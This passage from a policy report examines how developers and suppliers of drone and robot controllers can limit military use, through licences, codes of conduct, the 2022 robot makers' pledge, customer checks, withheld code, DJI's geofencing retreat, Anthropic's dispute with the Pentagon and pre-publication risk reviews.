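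Wider controls that required licenses for ordinary research on sensor faults would also slow work that keeps parcel drones from falling on people, while armed forces could still use everything published before the controls. Adaptive antennas, unpublished navigation code and hands-on help with integration are stronger candidates for scrutiny. A licensing officer can ask who will receive each of these, which is impossible for a file that anyone can download.

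## Can researchers and companies restrict their controllers to civilian use?

Developers decide whether to publish a controller, on what terms, and whom they will help to use it. They can attach a *domain restriction*, a legal, contractual or technical limit on where, when or for what a system may be used. These restrictions work reasonably well while the developer still holds something the user needs, such as unpublished code or an engineer's time, but they do little to stop a user who has a complete copy and is unwilling to comply. The table lists restrictions roughly from weakest to strongest.

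| Restriction | Who can enforce it | What happens once someone copies the software |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | Reviewers, before publication | It has no effect |
| Code of conduct | The project, over its own contributors | Outsiders can ignore it |
| Licence term | The copyright holder, in court | It still applies, but the holder has to find the user and sue |
| Customer check | The seller, before the sale | It doesn't reach later owners |
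| Withheld code or weights | The developer | The protection ends |
| Technical limit | The manufacturer, while it controls the machine's software | Anyone able to edit the copy can remove the limit |

### Impact statements

Conferences often ask researchers to discuss how others could misuse their work, but this can be easy to do. The checklist in *FlyingDrones* (2026), a paper that presents data for measuring motion in drone video, includes a question on whether the paper discusses harmful effects. The answer is yes because the paper acknowledges that others could use such data for surveillance. The checklist's guidelines mention releasing a model only to approved users as one possible precaution, but they don't require it.

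*SatNav* (2026), a benchmark for long-distance drone navigation from satellite images, names military operations as a possible use. It recommends precautions for real test flights, including a qualified operator, an immediate manual override and a plan for lost communications. These precautions protect people near the test site but do not restrict an armed force that reads the paper and builds its own drone.

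Reviewers can require a statement, but neither they nor the researchers can control what readers do. The statement is mainly useful if writing it makes the researchers reconsider what to release while they still have a choice.

### ArduPilot's rule against weapons

The volunteers who maintain the ArduPilot autopilot have adopted a code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018) in which developers promise not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use it. Contributors may not modify the code for weapons or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it, even outside the project. Maintainers can reject a contributor's work or ban that person. The project's newer instructions for AI coding assistants, kept alongside the code, also prohibit generating code that supports weaponisation.

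These rules apply only to people who take part in the project. Everyone else just has to follow the licence, and ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* tells businesses that they can use the code "without any authorization or involvement from our team". Ukraine's Security Service could therefore fly ArduPilot drones against Russian air bases without the project's permission. In a thread on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a reply on behalf of the developers acknowledges that people have used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts and says the team can do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses.

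Refusing support has some value, because the people who wrote the code are best placed to help fit it to a new airframe. But developers can apply the rule only if they know how the code will be used. According to the same forum reply, the team supports search-and-rescue equipment, and the border between such equipment and an armed version can be "tight". When a developer fixes a navigation bug for a rescue team, the fix also reaches every armed drone that uses the next version.

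### Could a licence forbid military use?

ArduPilot could not easily turn its code of conduct into a licence term. Its code is under the GNU General Public License, which grants rights that the copyright holders cannot revoke while users follow its conditions. Recipients may also remove any further restriction that someone adds, such as a ban on weapons. Changing the licence would need agreement from everyone who owns part of the code, and it would not affect copies that people already have.

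PX4 uses a different licence but has the same difficulty. Under the project's rules, contributions "must not impose any further constraints", so a laboratory could not give PX4 a method for surviving rotor failure on condition that only civilians use it. Such rules are normal for open-source software, because the most widely used definition of "open source" rules out restrictions on a program's field of use.

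Some developers publish software under licences that restrict its use. Meta's terms for its Llama language models, which anyone can download, prohibited military use, but *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) cites reports that both the American and Chinese militaries have used Llama. Meta made an exception for US national security agencies in November 2024, but it had no similar control over a Chinese military laboratory that already had the weights.

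To enforce a licence, the owner has to discover the breach, identify the user and find a court with power over that user. Each step is hard when the software was inside a drone that exploded abroad. A weapons company in a country with strong copyright law would probably avoid the software, since a lawsuit could stop its sales. Use restrictions are therefore more effective against businesses that governments can already regulate than against terrorists and hostile states.

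### The robot makers' pledge

Six robotics companies made a public promise on 6 October 2022. According to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), the signatories included Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Spot robot dog, and Unitree, its much cheaper Chinese competitor. The text, which one signatory published as ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, contains three commitments:

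- The companies will not weaponise their mobile general-purpose robots, or the software that makes them work, and will not support others who do.
- They will review customers' intended uses "when possible".
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The pledge does not provide for inspections or penalties. It also states that the companies are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The signatories acknowledged that their promise was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

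The US and Chinese militaries have both put weapons on Unitree robots. Martina (2026) reports in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 during an exercise in 2023. Sun (2026) reports in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* that Chinese state television showed the company's larger B1 robots carrying assault rifles in a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. A Chinese military video from 2025 showed a rifle on a Go2, the model that Wang and colleagues used to test their camera-loss controller, but nothing suggests that the armed robot ran their software.

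In August 2025 Unitree responded that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. This evidence doesn't contradict that statement or show that Unitree broke its promise not to arm robots itself, but the company's promise to review customers seems much less credible.

### What customer checks can catch

An investigation by Kharon, a firm that analyses security risks in business, found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work. At least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. In December 2022, two months after the pledge, one of them, North University of China, stated in procurement documents that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology".

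A seller who asked for those documents could have refused the order, though Kharon does not report whether Unitree saw them. Most cases are harder because universities buy robots for teaching and research, and a robot bought to study walking can later move to a weapons laboratory. Kharon could not establish how the Chinese military obtained the machines in its videos. A RAND researcher quoted by Kharon says new Chinese rules on military information would also make it illegal for Unitree to disclose some of what it knows.

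Some suppliers have stricter policies. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* bars the company from selling its drone products for military drones, military robots or weapon guidance systems. It also bans sales to Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other places under embargo. A supplier can easily enforce such a policy when the buyer is honest about the purpose, but it can't control resales, and a buyer can run free autopilot software on another company's hardware.

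In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which now includes 188 companies (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list*). Martina explains that the listing limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology but is not a sanction. It therefore makes another American exercise like the Marines' less likely but doesn't change the Chinese military's access to the technology.

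### Withholding code and weights

A developer who never releases the code doesn't have to find and sue anyone. The opposite choice is common in drone research. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which describes a learned controller for agile flight, comes with public code, test data and trained weights. Each version of the controller is a single file of about 73 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, downloading one takes

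73 × 8 / 100 ≈ 6 seconds.

After that, the developers can correct their own copy but can't recall anyone else's.

Withholding a controller only delays other groups, because they can develop their own. The delay varies by group. If a group needs time *R* to recreate the controller and time *A* to adapt a public one, withholding delays the group by *R* − *A*. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Adapt public code | Recreate it | Delay |
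|---|---|---|---|
| Large state programme | 1 month | 6 months | 5 months |
| Civilian university laboratory | 1 month | 12 months | 11 months |
| Small armed group | 6 months | 5 years | 4.5 years |

On these numbers, secrecy is most useful against the small armed group and least useful against the state. It also delays the civilian laboratory more than twice as long as it delays the state.

Unitree's history shows how much published research can help a capable competitor. The US Army funded a research alliance on robots from 2010 to 2020 and published its findings. Ben Katz worked on a small robot dog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described its actuators, the motor units that move the legs, in his master's thesis. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies. He told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched his robot almost "to the millimeter".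 Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently, and Martina writes that Unitree did nothing underhanded in using published research.

Keeping the design secret might have slowed Unitree, but the design was only part of the company's advantage. Another researcher from the same laboratory credited Unitree, which sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, with the engineering needed for mass production. Katz also thought that cheap actuators had advanced robotics as a whole.

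A developer can choose a middle option between secrecy and full release. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, and SpaceX could block Russian users of Starlink because every message passed through its network. But a drone that has to survive jamming must carry its controller on board, so the supplier can't depend on a remote connection to withdraw access. The supplier can still keep the source code private and provide only the compiled version.

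### DJI's retreat from no-fly zones

A manufacturer can also build limits into the machine. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market, introduced a *geofencing* system in 2013. The drone compared its position with a map and would not fly in certain areas, such as around airports and prisons, unless DJI unlocked the area. DJI (2025) describes the system as voluntary and says it was meant to keep people from entering restricted airspace unintentionally.

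DJI has since replaced the blocks with app warnings that don't stop users from flying, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* confirms. The change began in parts of Europe in January 2024 and reached the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI began extending it to the rest of the world on 17 November 2025, according to DroneXL (2025).

In a second statement, DJI gives several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible, and none had made geofencing mandatory in more than a decade. Many now require drones to broadcast an identification signal instead, which helps the police find an offender. The blocks also delayed legitimate flights. A rescue team with instant approval from the aviation authority still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request.

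The delay to rescue teams is a serious problem. DJI's claim that the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk" is a weaker argument, because the company offers no data. Calling the system an educational tool also understates what the old version did, which was to enforce a rule by preventing drones from taking off. DJI's retreat shows that a company can drop a voluntary limit whenever it wants.

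Geofencing has never been a strong barrier to military use. Righetti and Boulanin note that armed groups such as Islamic State have found ways to counter no-fly zones. A geofence also fails when the drone's position estimate is wrong, as does an area limit on an armed drone.

Limits on speed and payload avoid that problem but can't separate civilian from military flights. A controller can estimate how much weight a drone is carrying from the thrust it needs to hover, but it can't determine whether that weight is medicine or explosive. A limit low enough to exclude every weapon would also ground parcel drones.

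ArduPilot's licence is another obstacle because it requires a company that sells a consumer drone with updatable ArduPilot software to let the buyer replace that software. The rule helps owners keep a drone working after its maker stops supporting it, but it also prevents the manufacturer from locking in a geofence.

### A supplier's limit and a government's refusal

A government can reject a supplier's restrictions. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude AI models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

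In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

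The dispute concerns general AI models and sets no rule for flight controllers, but part of the appeals court's reasoning could still affect them. The court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier can enforce a restriction after a sale only if it keeps some control over the product, which gives a military customer reason to distrust the product. A drone company that could disable its controllers remotely would face the same objection, and an enemy might learn to disable them too.

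### Decisions before publication

Because control is hard to recover after release, several proposals focus on what researchers do beforehand. Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, an arms researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, want roboticists to develop their own guidance. They point out that preprint servers in biology and medicine screen papers for dangerous material, but robotics has no similar screening. Their roadmap covers education, incentives for risk assessment, moderation of high-risk material and agreed red lines.

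They suggest that researchers score a project from 1 to 3 for the likelihood of misuse and from 1 to 3 for its severity, then multiply:

risk = likelihood × severity.

A score of 9 calls for drastic measures, such as not publishing, while a score of 1 may need none. Righetti and Boulanin rate drone flight-control software higher than an open-source surgical robot because the software is easier to misuse directly and can cause harm on a larger scale. They also consider a theoretical paper less dangerous than mature, documented software.

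The score doesn't measure how much a particular release adds to what is already public. An autopilot that holds a drone level might score 9, but withholding another one would achieve almost nothing because ArduPilot is free. A tested package for long-range navigation under jamming could have the same score and give users something they can't already get. Reviewers should also check what is already available.

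If a project looks risky, researchers could publish the equations and simulation results first, then give the trained controller to laboratories that accept conditions, and release it more widely if no problems appear. Righetti and Boulanin cite OpenAI's gradual release of its GPT models as a precedent for such *staged release*. The comparison is imperfect because a company that hosts a model can see how people use it, but developers receive no data from a copied flight controller. They may learn of misuse only from evidence at a crash site.

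Researchers could at least state what they have withheld. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) states that "nothing is held back for release on request". Its code is public, and all its data, including about 46 gigabytes of records from individual trials, will become public when a journal accepts the paper. A paper with a restricted controller could likewise list what is withheld, why, and who may apply for it. Other researchers could then judge which results they can reproduce.

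In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose a larger role for researchers. The two, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that diplomats need technical help to verify any agreement on military AI. Their model is a Cold War treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

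Nobody has an equivalent measurement for a drone's software. An inspector could check that a drone carries an approved version, but its owner could install another the next day. Researchers who understand these controllers are well placed to work on that problem. However, Fujimoto and Benz, who write mainly about advanced AI models and nuclear stability, concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come. They see more immediate promise in measures that build trust through openness about military research.

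### Objections and replies

Restrictions can slow work that makes civilian machines safer. When code is public, other engineers can find errors in it, and a small company can use a tested autopilot instead of writing a worse one. Righetti and Boulanin agree that indiscriminate closure would be "very damaging", and propose restricting only the riskiest parts. That seems right for flight controllers. As with export controls, restricting basic work on fault tolerance would mainly hurt civilian safety. Fewer civilian operators need to navigate for an hour under jamming, so withholding a finished system that can do this would harm them less.

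Voluntary restrictions constrain only the companies and researchers who choose to follow them. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign the 2022 pledge, has shipped about 1,000 robot dogs, mostly to military and government customers for surveillance and search. A company that turns down military work may lose the sale to one that accepts it. None of the American robotics researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted to keep government-funded work secret. They preferred policies that would help American companies bring it to market faster.

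A restriction can be useful without stopping everyone, since it still delays a small armed group. This argument is much weaker for a state with its own engineers, and there the competitive problem needs a rule that covers every company. Boston Dynamics' chief executive asked for such a policy when the pledge appeared. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory certification and clearer liability for civilian robots, with industry standards filling the gap until governments act.

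A broad ban on military use would also cover interceptor drones that protect cities, and Holybro's policy makes no exception for them. One participant in the ArduPilot thread defended using the autopilot to protect civilians, arguing that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), by an independent researcher in Rwanda, describes software for detecting hostile drones. The researcher released it openly after judging that the protection it offers outweighs the "marginal dual-use risk" of a system that only detects drones.

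Developers can reduce this drawback by restricting particular functions instead of all military customers. Anthropic's two conditions would still have allowed many military uses of Claude, while ArduPilot's code of conduct forbids its contributors to work on any armed system, including a defensive one. But a narrow limit is harder for the maker of a flight controller to apply, because the controller works the same way whether a person or a program chose the target, and the targeting software may come from another company.
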